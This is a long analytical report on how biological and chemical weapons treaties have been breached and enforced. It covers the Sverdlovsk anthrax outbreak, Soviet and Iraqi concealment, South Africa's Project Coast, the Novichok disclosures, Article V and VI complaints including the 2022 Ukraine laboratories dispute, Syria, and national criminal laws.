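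The Soviet collapse allowed Meselson's team to work in the city in 1992 and 1993. The team published its results in Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The researchers did not have the hospital records, so they used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, along with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and the families and friends of the dead. They confirmed 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived.

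The researchers knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked, so they worked out where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Five men who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city had attended reserve training classes at an army base next to the laboratory, beginning on Monday 2 April.

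Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of Monday 2 April, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and the first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. Infected meat could hardly have produced this pattern. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory that Monday.

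Meselson and colleagues established how people caught the disease, but not what work the laboratory was doing, whether that work broke the Convention, or what caused the release. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Convention allows, and that they knew of no leak.

Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. But he worked for Biopreparat, while the laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Defence, and Western inspectors have never been able to check his account at the site. Later disclosures by defectors and Russian officials about the programme as a whole are better evidence of a breach.

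### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

By the mid-1980s the United States was using its yearly compliance reports to accuse the Soviet Union of breaching the convention, and it shared a good deal of intelligence with Britain. But American and British leaders gave the issue little attention until 1989, when Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He had run Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, and he told the British how large the network was and that it was engineering new germs. Zilinskas dates his defection to March, while Hoffman dates it to late October.

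Hoffman's documents show Soviet officials debating how much to admit. In December 1989 they decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and offering the United States some information about biological work. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that exchanging information would contradict the country's repeated claims that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

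On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman describes the letter as highly selective. Gorbachev's earlier role remains unclear. That August Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons". He hinted in his memoirs that he had not been honest.

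In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the Convention. In April he issued a decree banning work that breached it. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the 1979 outbreak, and in May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for it.

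Yeltsin had practical reasons to be frank. The US Senate had made funding for dismantling Russian strategic weapons depend on the US president certifying that Russia was committed to moving towards compliance with its arms control treaties. Yeltsin also did not control the programme he was disowning. The General Staff directorate responsible for biological defence insisted in 1992 that all weapons work had stopped in 1975. Ministers later renamed this directorate but kept its staff, and put it under the general who had headed the Soviet programme since 1985.

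Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole, and he had taken part in the first exchange of visits with the Americans and the British. He confirmed that the Soviets had deceived their visitors.

### The mutual visits

In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, described the visits in the Verification Yearbook (2002). Months of negotiation over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk they closed some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The team left more suspicious but without proof.

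A Soviet team toured four American sites that December. They saw derelict equipment from the programme that had ended in 1969, and test grids in Utah that still worked. They said this amounted to a mothballed weapons capability, and the Americans and British suspected the Soviet Union of much the same.

In a more formal agreement with the United States and Britain in September 1992, Russia promised to open any non-military biological site to visitors at any time, with "unlimited access, selections of samples" and talks with staff (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1992). Follow-up rules in May 1993 withdrew much of this access to protect commercial secrets, restricting sampling and recordings and letting hosts limit what visitors saw.

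American and British teams visited two Russian sites in October 1993 and two in January 1994, according to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors, but Russia would let the teams into those organisations only if they gave up other sites on their list. The teams still found large production halls in reinforced buildings and space for filling weapons. Kelly judged that this confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention after 1975, although it fell short of a "smoking gun".

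The Russians made return visits to three American sites in February and March 1994, and to a vaccine company in Liverpool in late March. One of the American sites, a wartime plant in Indiana owned by the drug company Pfizer, had been built to produce anthrax weapons. Kelly says its equipment plainly dated from the 1940s, but in April Radio Moscow reported that Pfizer was producing biological weapons. Pfizer had let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the American drug industry's anger over the visits was one reason the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001.

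The main reason the process ended was that no Western team ever entered the Russian military's biological laboratories. Kelly describes Biopreparat as the edge of the programme, with the military at its centre. In 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia confidential accounts of their past programmes, but Russia's account fell far short of what they expected. In August 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open the military sites, but the visits never took place.

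The Western governments share some of the blame. They accepted reciprocal visits, which let Russia respond to questions about its sites by asking about theirs, and by the mid-1990s they had other business with Yeltsin that seemed more likely to succeed. The process ended after the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and received no reply.

### Russia's position and its accusers'

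Russia's account has changed several times. Yeltsin said in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. According to Zilinskas, a critic of the Russian government, Russia reversed this position after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999 and has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the Convention allows.

Russian officials also say that their own work has been defensive. When Alibek claimed in 1998 that Russia was still developing biological weapons, they replied that it was only doing research such as creating better vaccines, RFE/RL (1998) reported. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In the mid-1990s, Russian officials in turn claimed that American drug plants gave the US government a reserve capacity to make weapons, and cited this as their reason for delaying access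 to Russia's military laboratories.

The evidence for the Soviet programme is much stronger than the evidence for Russia's charge against the American companies, which rested mainly on equipment left over from before 1969. The Soviet evidence includes the testimony of senior insiders, the internal papers of 1989 and 1990, Yeltsin's admission and a large anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which the US Department of Defense dismantled, as GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) records. The secret American projects of the late 1990s would have given Russia a better argument, but they began after the visits had ended. What Russia did after 1992 is harder to judge, because that evidence comes mostly from defectors and intelligence services, and outsiders have never seen the military laboratories.

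### What the ban achieved

The Convention did not stop the Soviet programme. It may have made biological weapons more attractive to the Soviet Union, which would be the only major power that had them if its rivals gave theirs up.

Secrecy cost money. Biopreparat built or acquired businesses, including two in Vilnius, that reportedly served only as cover. After Pasechnik defected, it also had to move or destroy the equipment at its idle plants. Nobody has worked out the total cost. Leitenberg reports that Biopreparat had a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s, but that also paid for civilian products, some of which the country needed anyway.

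Secrecy also reduced the weapons' military value because, as Zilinskas points out, a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. The work probably suffered too, because scientists who could not discuss it freely had fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes or learn practical skills. However, Zilinskas calls the programme the most sophisticated in the world, and any weaknesses may partly reflect the state of Soviet biology, which was already behind the West's. The Soviet Union also kept its nuclear work secret, although no treaty forced it to, and still built effective weapons. The ban therefore explains only part of the secrecy and the harm it did to the programme.

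The Convention was more useful once the programme had come to light. Without it, Pasechnik would have exposed a lawful weapons programme, and the Americans and British could have objected to it only as a threat. Because the programme was illegal, they could demand that it end, and the Senate could tie American money to compliance. But the ban also gave Soviet officials a reason to keep lying, because by 1990 an honest answer would have meant admitting that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention.

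## How hidden programmes in Iraq, South Africa and elsewhere came to light

Iraq is the nearest thing to a test of what inspectors achieve with full access. Western visitors never entered the Soviet military's biological laboratories, but the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had almost unlimited access in Iraq from 1991. It still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed, wrongly, that Iraq still had them. South Africa's secret programme and a Soviet family of nerve agents came to light without any inspectors.

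### Four years of denials

In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons programme. Officials then removed records from the sites involved, cleaned and renovated the buildings, rearranged the equipment and prepared cover stories, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August, Iraq admitted that one site, Salman Pak, had done military research on germs, but said the work had not gone beyond the laboratory. In later declarations it described a small defensive project with a staff of ten.

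Iraq had built a large germ weapons plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad and presented it as a maker of animal feed. Inspectors who visited in September 1991 were suspicious because air-defence units surrounded the plant, some of its buildings looked like bunkers, and the feed business made little economic sense. But their samples tested negative at the one laboratory that analysed them. The inspectors also assumed that a germ weapons plant would protect its workers better than this one did. Iraq later said it had accepted the risk to them.

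Foreign intelligence services gave the inspectors little help. Governments referred suspected sites to them, but UNMOVIC reports that none of these had been part of the programme, and that no government had named Al Hakam or two other production sites. In October 1991 the UN's chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents.

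### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to work out how much equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow microbes. A weapons plant needs far more of them than hospitals, which use small amounts to identify infections. That December the inspectors wrote to a handful of governments asking about sales to Iraq. Israel supplied records showing sales of 10 tons of media, according to the news agency JTA.

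UNSCOM reported in April 1995 that an Iraqi government import office had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, and the other 17 tonnes were missing.

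Iraq said its import office had mistakenly ordered too much growth media, and in the wrong packaging. The media came in large drums, but hospitals need small packs that they can use up before the contents spoil. Iraq said the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals, even though tonnes of the same media sat unused in storage. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

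Any one of these claims might have been true, but together they were very hard to believe. UNSCOM still had no sample or weapon that proved production, and it concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the media to make biological agents. *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, by the former inspector Kraatz-Wadsack, gives slightly higher totals of 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 missing, probably because she counts purchases from more than one year.

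### The admissions of July and August 1995

At the end of May 1995, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if the inspectors declared the chemical and missile questions closed. He hoped to get the oil embargo lifted. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) partly met this condition by describing the remaining chemical and missile issues as no longer significant. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and made large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons.

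Iraq repeated that denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had headed the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. The Iraqi government accused him of hiding information from the inspectors and from his own colleagues, and invited Ekéus back. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, as UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) records. It later revised the bomb count to 157. Iraq had deployed these weapons at four locations in January 1991 and kept them there throughout the Gulf War.

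On 20 August Ekéus publicly complained that he had not received a single document. As he prepared to leave, an Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm, which the general said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes containing well over half a million pages on Iraq's weapons programmes, most of them about nuclear work.

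The inspectors obtained the July admission mainly by comparing Iraq's story with records of what foreign companies had sold it. Hussein Kamel's defection led to the August admission, apparently because Iraq expected him to talk. Iraq had already confessed by the time Ekéus left Baghdad and met him. Without the embargo, Iraq would have had little reason to answer questions at any point.

In 1996 Iraq destroyed Al Hakam under UN supervision. Inspectors continued to monitor about eighty sites, including breweries and dairies, mostly through unannounced visits. UNMOVIC believed that this monitoring deterred Iraq from restarting its programme. UNMOVIC was partly judging its own work, but the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also found no direct evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996. The group's *Biological Warfare* concluded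 that Iraq had given up the programme because its discovery would have made relief from sanctions less likely.

Few other countries are likely to face inspections like these. By the end of 1995 UNSCOM had spent about 100 million dollars on all its operations, not counting the staff and services that governments provided directly. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the commission's power to go anywhere at any time as an unlikely model for future inspections.

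### The mobile laboratories

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. Just over a year later, American intelligence agencies began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he claimed that Iraq had built seven of these factories and that three had started production.

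The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to study the intelligence failure, found that the Americans had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball by September 2001. The German service that questioned him did not give them direct access to him. In December 2000 analysts still wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, was telling senators that "we know" Iraq could produce them in mobile units. In October the intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons.

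Confidence had grown much more than the evidence. A hundred reports had come from one man, so they amounted to a single source. Three other informants had each supplied one report about mobile facilities. Analysts treated these as confirmation, but all three informants later proved unreliable in some way, and one withdrew his claim in October 2003.

Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion began the next month. In April Kurdish troops found a suspicious trailer near Mosul, and American troops later found a second. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, said the first was very similar to the one Powell had described. He added that American and British experts could see no use for it except the one the defector had given.

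Outside experts suggested that Iraq might have built the trailers to make pesticides or service missiles. According to The Washington Times (2003), the CIA replied that they were "not on the scene" and probably lacked full information. But the government's reasoning was close to circular, because officials relied on Curveball's story to identify the trailers and then cited the trailers as evidence for his story.

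The Iraq Survey Group examined both trailers and concluded that their makers had almost certainly designed them only to generate hydrogen. It found no documents, sites or witnesses to support the claim of mobile production. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

The group did discover that Iraq's security services had run a series of undeclared laboratories in the Baghdad area, which both UN commissions had missed. A secret team under the intelligence service had worked on poisons for assassination until the mid-1990s and had killed people in its experiments. The group found no evidence that any of this served a military programme.

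### Why Iraq produced both errors

Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991 without UN witnesses. It later said the order had been oral, and none of its representatives seemed able to remember the exact date. The secret destruction helped to hide the programme until 1995 and afterwards left Iraq unable to prove that the weapons were gone. UNSCOM (1999) reported that it had no firm basis to compare what Iraq had made with what it had destroyed. By March 2003 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 128 of 157 bombs. The Project on Defense Alternatives also lists about 2,160 kilograms of growth media whose fate remained unverified.

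Missing material had been a good clue in 1995, and analysts who remembered this had reason to read the gaps in 2002 the same way, although those gaps were left over from the old programme. The WMD Commission found that American agencies had substantially underestimated Iraq's programme before the Gulf War, partly because Iraq had deceived them, and that this experience influenced their later assessments. Iraq gave them further grounds for suspicion because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, it continued to lie to the UN about its old stocks until the 2003 war.

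Curveball's story was also unusually hard to disprove because the factories he described were mobile. If inspectors found nothing at a site, the factory could have been driven away the day before.

The main difference between the two cases is that inspectors could test their suspicions in Iraq in 1995, but nobody could check Curveball's claims there until inspectors returned in November 2002. In 1995, inspectors questioned Iraqi officials about specific purchases, and the officials could not explain them convincingly. After returning in 2002, inspectors visited facilities connected with the old programme and found no evidence of forbidden work, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). Hussein Kamel had also told the UN in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons.

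The American government therefore had good evidence against its claim before the war, but it was evidence that something did not exist. UNMOVIC later wrote that proving a negative is in many cases "a mission impossible" for a country under inspection.

### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. In 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme led by an army doctor, Wouter Basson. The military justified the programme as a defence against chemical weapons that Soviet-backed forces in Angola might use. Much of the biological work had little to do with defending soldiers and included preparing poisons to kill individual opponents of apartheid.

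The military ran the project through front companies. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria, did the biological work. Both looked like private research firms, so they could recruit civilian scientists and buy supplies without revealing that the military was their customer. The arrangement also put a great deal of public money into private companies with very little supervision, which later attracted fraud investigators.

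The programme began to collapse during the negotiations to end apartheid. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk asked an air force general, Pierre Steyn, to investigate covert activities in the military. De Klerk dismissed or retired 23 officers that December, and the government shut the programme down in 1993. South Africa's Office for Serious Economic Offences investigated Basson's finances. The American and British governments protested privately to de Klerk about the programme in April 1994.

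The best evidence emerged by chance. In January 1997 police arrested Basson in a drugs operation, and investigators then found trunks full of project documents at the home of one of his associates. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was examining the crimes of the apartheid era, used the documents in hearings in June and July 1998. The government wanted the hearings closed because it feared they would spread knowledge about weapons, but the commission held them largely in public. Scientists described their work, and the commission examined a 1989 list of items that Roodeplaat had supplied, including poisoned chocolate and cigarettes.

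UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa, which it says admitted its past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. This is true of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which de Klerk disclosed in March 1993 and international inspectors checked. He made no similar disclosure about Project Coast. South Africans uncovered it themselves, with the help of a change of government, a fraud inquiry and a drugs arrest. The inquiry and the arrest might not have happened if the old government had stayed in power and kept control of its police.

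### The Novichok agents

From the early 1970s Soviet chemists developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, at a state institute in Moscow and other sites. They continued this work throughout the 1980s, while Soviet diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped making chemical weapons and invited foreign diplomats to see its munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga, but it did not show them the new agents.

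This work did not violate a ban on developing chemical weapons, because no treaty yet contained one. But it clearly contradicted the Soviet Union's proposals in Geneva. A government that expects a ban has an incentive to finish its research first, and it can also look for agents that the new treaty will not list. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute, later said that finding such agents was one purpose of the programme.

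Mirzayanov had been responsible for protecting the institute against foreign spies, so he knew what it was hiding. Negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in early September 1992. Later that month Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new, more powerful nerve agent. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a colleague whom the agent had injured in a laboratory accident in 1987, also spoke to reporters.

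Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October and charged him with disclosing state secrets. His trial, which was closed to the public, began in January 1994 amid protests from scientists and human rights groups abroad, and prosecutors dropped the case that March. The charge made his account more believable because it implied that the secrets he disclosed were real. Russia has since denied that it ever had a programme called Novichok.

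The disclosure had little effect on the treaty. Governments did not add the agents to its lists. Adding them would have meant publishing chemical information that might help other weapon makers. In 2013 the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

The Salisbury poisoning of March 2018 removed that doubt. The organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. In November 2019 the parties adopted two proposals to extend the list of the most restricted chemicals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The additions were the first to any of the treaty's lists since it was written, and took effect in June 2020, nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov's article.

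### What exposed each programme

People with inside knowledge helped to expose all four programmes in the table below. Inspectors obtained an admission largely through their own work only in Iraq, where they were acting for the Security Council, not under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Convention did give the American and British governments a legal basis for their protests to the Soviet Union and South Africa. The table can include only exposed programmes, so it cannot show how often such programmes stay secret.

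| Programme | Treaty status at the time | Years hidden | What exposed it | What the treaty's own machinery contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Party to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 | 16, from 1973 to Pasechnik's defection in 1989 | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission | A 1989 confidence-building return that named more institutes, but no inspection |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Signed the Convention in 1972, ratified in 1991 | 10, from the programme's revival in 1985 to 1995 | UN inspectors, suppliers' records and Hussein Kamel's defection | Nothing, because the inspectors' powers came from the Security Council |
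| South Africa's Project Coast | Party to the Convention from 1975 | 13 from the American and British governments at most, 17 from the public | Domestic inquiries, a drugs arrest and public hearings | No inspection and no formal complaint |
| Soviet Novichok agents | No ban on development yet, chemical treaty under negotiation | About 20, from the early 1970s to 1992 | Mirzayanov and his colleagues | Nothing at the time, then laboratory confirmation in 2018 and new listings in 2019 |

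## What happens to a state or scientist that breaks the ban

No government faced punishment under the Biological Weapons Convention for any of those four programmes. A Security Council embargo deprived Iraq of most of its oil income for years, but the Council first imposed it because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The Convention sets no penalties. A party that suspects a breach can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Article IV leaves each party to deal with individuals through its own laws.

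### Consultation under Article V

Article V does not set out a procedure for consultations. The parties agreed on one at their 1986 review conference, which allows any party to call a formal meeting open to all of them. They have held two such meetings.

Cuba called for the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American government plane release a mist over Matanzas province in October 1996, and the insects turned up in potato fields there that December. The United States replied that the plane was on its way to spray drug crops in Colombia, and that the pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to the airliner.

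The parties met in Geneva in August 1997 and then sent in written opinions. In December the chairman, the British diplomat Ian Soutar, reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because of the subject's technical complexity and the passage of time. Cuba's evidence was mostly that the insect had appeared at a time and place that matched the flight, and the insect had already been spreading through the Caribbean by other means for about a decade. But the parties also had no inspectors, and they met ten months after the flight.

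Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and submitted documents that it said came from Ukraine. The American and Ukrainian delegations answered with presentations on their public health cooperation. The meeting ended on 9 September without agreement on an outcome. The consensus rule required Russia, the United States and Ukraine all to accept any finding.

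Ukraine's health ministry now says that the consultations did not confirm Russia's accusations, according to UNN's *Минздрав раскрыл правду об американских биолабораториях и образцах патогенов*. This is true, but they did not reject the accusations either. The consultations were useful mainly because other governments heard detailed answers and could form their own opinions.

### The Security Council vote of 2 November 2022

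In October 2022 Russia became the first party to file a complaint under Article VI. It proposed a resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Security Council members, including Russia and the United States, to investigate and report within weeks.

Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council on 27 October that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programmes in Ukraine (Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022)). UN officials had said the same in March. Ebo added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so his statement did not support Russia's claim, but did not rule it out either.

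On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The other ten members abstained. The three opponents dismissed the complaint as disinformation and said the September meeting had already answered it. China argued that an investigation could settle the doubts. Some abstaining members found Russia's evidence too weak, while others had reservations about the proposed commission or wanted the parties to keep consulting.

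A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if nobody had a veto. If it had won nine, any one of the three opponents could still have blocked it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but members seldom follow this rule, and both Russia and the United States voted in November. A permanent member can therefore usually protect itself or an ally from an investigation. In 1990 the American and British governments had good evidence against the Soviet Union, but they protested in Moscow instead of going to the Council.

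### Investigations by the Secretary-General

The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack without the Security Council's permission. The General Assembly gave him this role in 1987, and the Council endorsed it the next year. Any UN member can report an attack, and he can send a team of experts nominated by governments. In 2013 such a team confirmed that sarin had killed people in Ghouta, near Damascus, though its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack.

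The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it does not apply to research. Its methods would not suit research either. Investigators examine patients, interview witnesses and take samples from the place of the attack, but if a secret laboratory has released nothing, there are no patients, witnesses or attack site. Investigators also need the host government's permission to enter the country.

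Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and fifteen other states asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism's rules, whose core has not changed since 1990. Rules that old would probably benefit from some revision. But a review would also give governments that dislike the Secretary-General's independence a chance to restrict it.

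### The Ukrainian laboratories in 2026

The dispute over Ukraine revived on 12 June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US Director of National Intelligence, released documents on American funding for foreign laboratories. Her office's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) said that many of these laboratories had worked with dangerous pathogens, sometimes making them more dangerous, and that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence. A week later Russia's Defence Ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the Convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

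| Subject | What the American release contains | What Russia claims |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | American money for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including over 40 in Ukraine | The money paid for military research |
| Pathogens | Some laboratories held the germs that cause diseases such as plague and anthrax | The choice of germs points to weapons work |
| Odesa | A map that labels the city as a biological weapons storage site | The United States has identified an Odesa laboratory as a weapons store |
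| The Convention | No allegation in the press release of a weapons programme or a breach | Ukraine broke the Convention |

According to Point.md's *Ministerul Afacerilor Externe al Ucrainei*, the Pentagon openly acknowledged the funding in March 2022. It said it had spent about 200 million dollars since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities, and had run similar projects with Russian state institutions until 2014.

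The label on Odesa, described in The Western Journal's *Tulsi Gabbard Releases 'Never Before Seen Intelligence' Exposing US-Funded Biolabs in Ukraine*, is the most damaging detail in the release, but it is poorly sourced. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter openly hostile to Gabbard, found that her evidence consisted of four slides, none from a finished intelligence product. One was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins. The journalist Christopher Miller, cited in NV's *Заява директорки нацрозвідки США про «біолабораторії»*, pointed out that the map also put Kyiv in the wrong place and gave another city a name that does not exist.

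According to Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who heads Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that Ukraine's current problems were rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis, so laboratories that studied other diseases must have been developing weapons. This is a weak inference, because health services also keep samples of rare and dangerous germs to recognise outbreaks. Rtishchev also alleged that an institute in Kharkiv held large stocks of several germs. Large stocks would matter more, because Article I limits quantities, but no independent investigator has confirmed the allegation.

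In September the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that Ukraine and the United States had not answered Russia's questions, and took this as proof that they could not dispute its facts (Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*). But Ukraine had publicly rejected the accusations the day after Gabbard's release, and both countries had given detailed answers in 2022. In October another Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, cited the Odesa label as an explicit American designation, according to Sputnik Serbia's *Русија* (2026). Russia can keep repeating the charge because the Convention has no body that could confirm or dismiss it.

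### Blame for chemical attacks in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a body that can decide who carried out an attack, but it gained this power only after the Security Council had stopped investigating who was responsible. In 2015 the Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the government for several attacks, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Its work ended in late 2017 after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed proposals to extend its mandate.

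The parties to the chemical treaty can outvote an objector. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own organisation assign blame for chemical attacks. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for more attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had imposed this penalty.

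This did little harm to President Bashar al-Assad. Russia and China had already vetoed Security Council sanctions over chemical weapons in February 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base that April and bombed other sites with Britain and France a year later, both times without the Council's approval. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

His government had also kept some of its weapons. In May 2026 Syria's new government announced that it had found a hidden cache, which according to Pandora Report included more than 50 bombs of the type dropped on Khan Shaykhun. Investigators had established years earlier who dropped such bombs, but these were found only after the government changed. By November inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 munitions, according to the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the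 Conference of the States Parties*.

The organisation also depends on its members for money. By September 2026 the United States had not paid the 17 million dollars it owed for the year, about a fifth of the organisation's budget, and the organisation's financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel inspections. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter from chemical weapons experts urging the American government to pay.

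An attack is also far easier to investigate than research. In Syria, investigators had evidence from victims, witnesses, bomb fragments and contaminated soil, and they could compare the chemical traces with Syria's declared stocks. A similar organisation for biological weapons could probably assign blame for an attack, but it would have much less evidence if it suspected a laboratory of banned research.

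### Laws against individuals

Article IV of the Convention requires parties to pass national laws, but the Convention does not specify the penalties. Some parties passed criminal laws soon after joining, and others took decades.

Resolution 1540 extended the duty to pass such laws to every UN member in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's private network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. States must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They must also outlaw attempts, assistance and financing. A Security Council committee collects reports on their laws but cannot punish states that do nothing.

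Security Council Resolution 1540 does not mention research. It defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without a state's lawful authority, so a scientist in a government weapons programme could claim to have that authority. A court might rule that no order to break the Convention is lawful, but only if the scientist were brought before it.

The United States passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 about fifteen years after ratifying the Convention. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helps a foreign state to do so, can go to prison for life. In 2001 Congress added a lesser crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can bring this lesser charge without proving that the holder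 wanted a weapon. The amendment lists "bona fide research" among the acceptable purposes.

The first people convicted under the Act were Douglas Baker and Leroy Wheeler, who were members of an anti-government group in Minnesota, not scientists. They had obtained ricin, a poison from castor beans. Baker's wife took it to the authorities after a quarrel, and a jury convicted both men in 1995.

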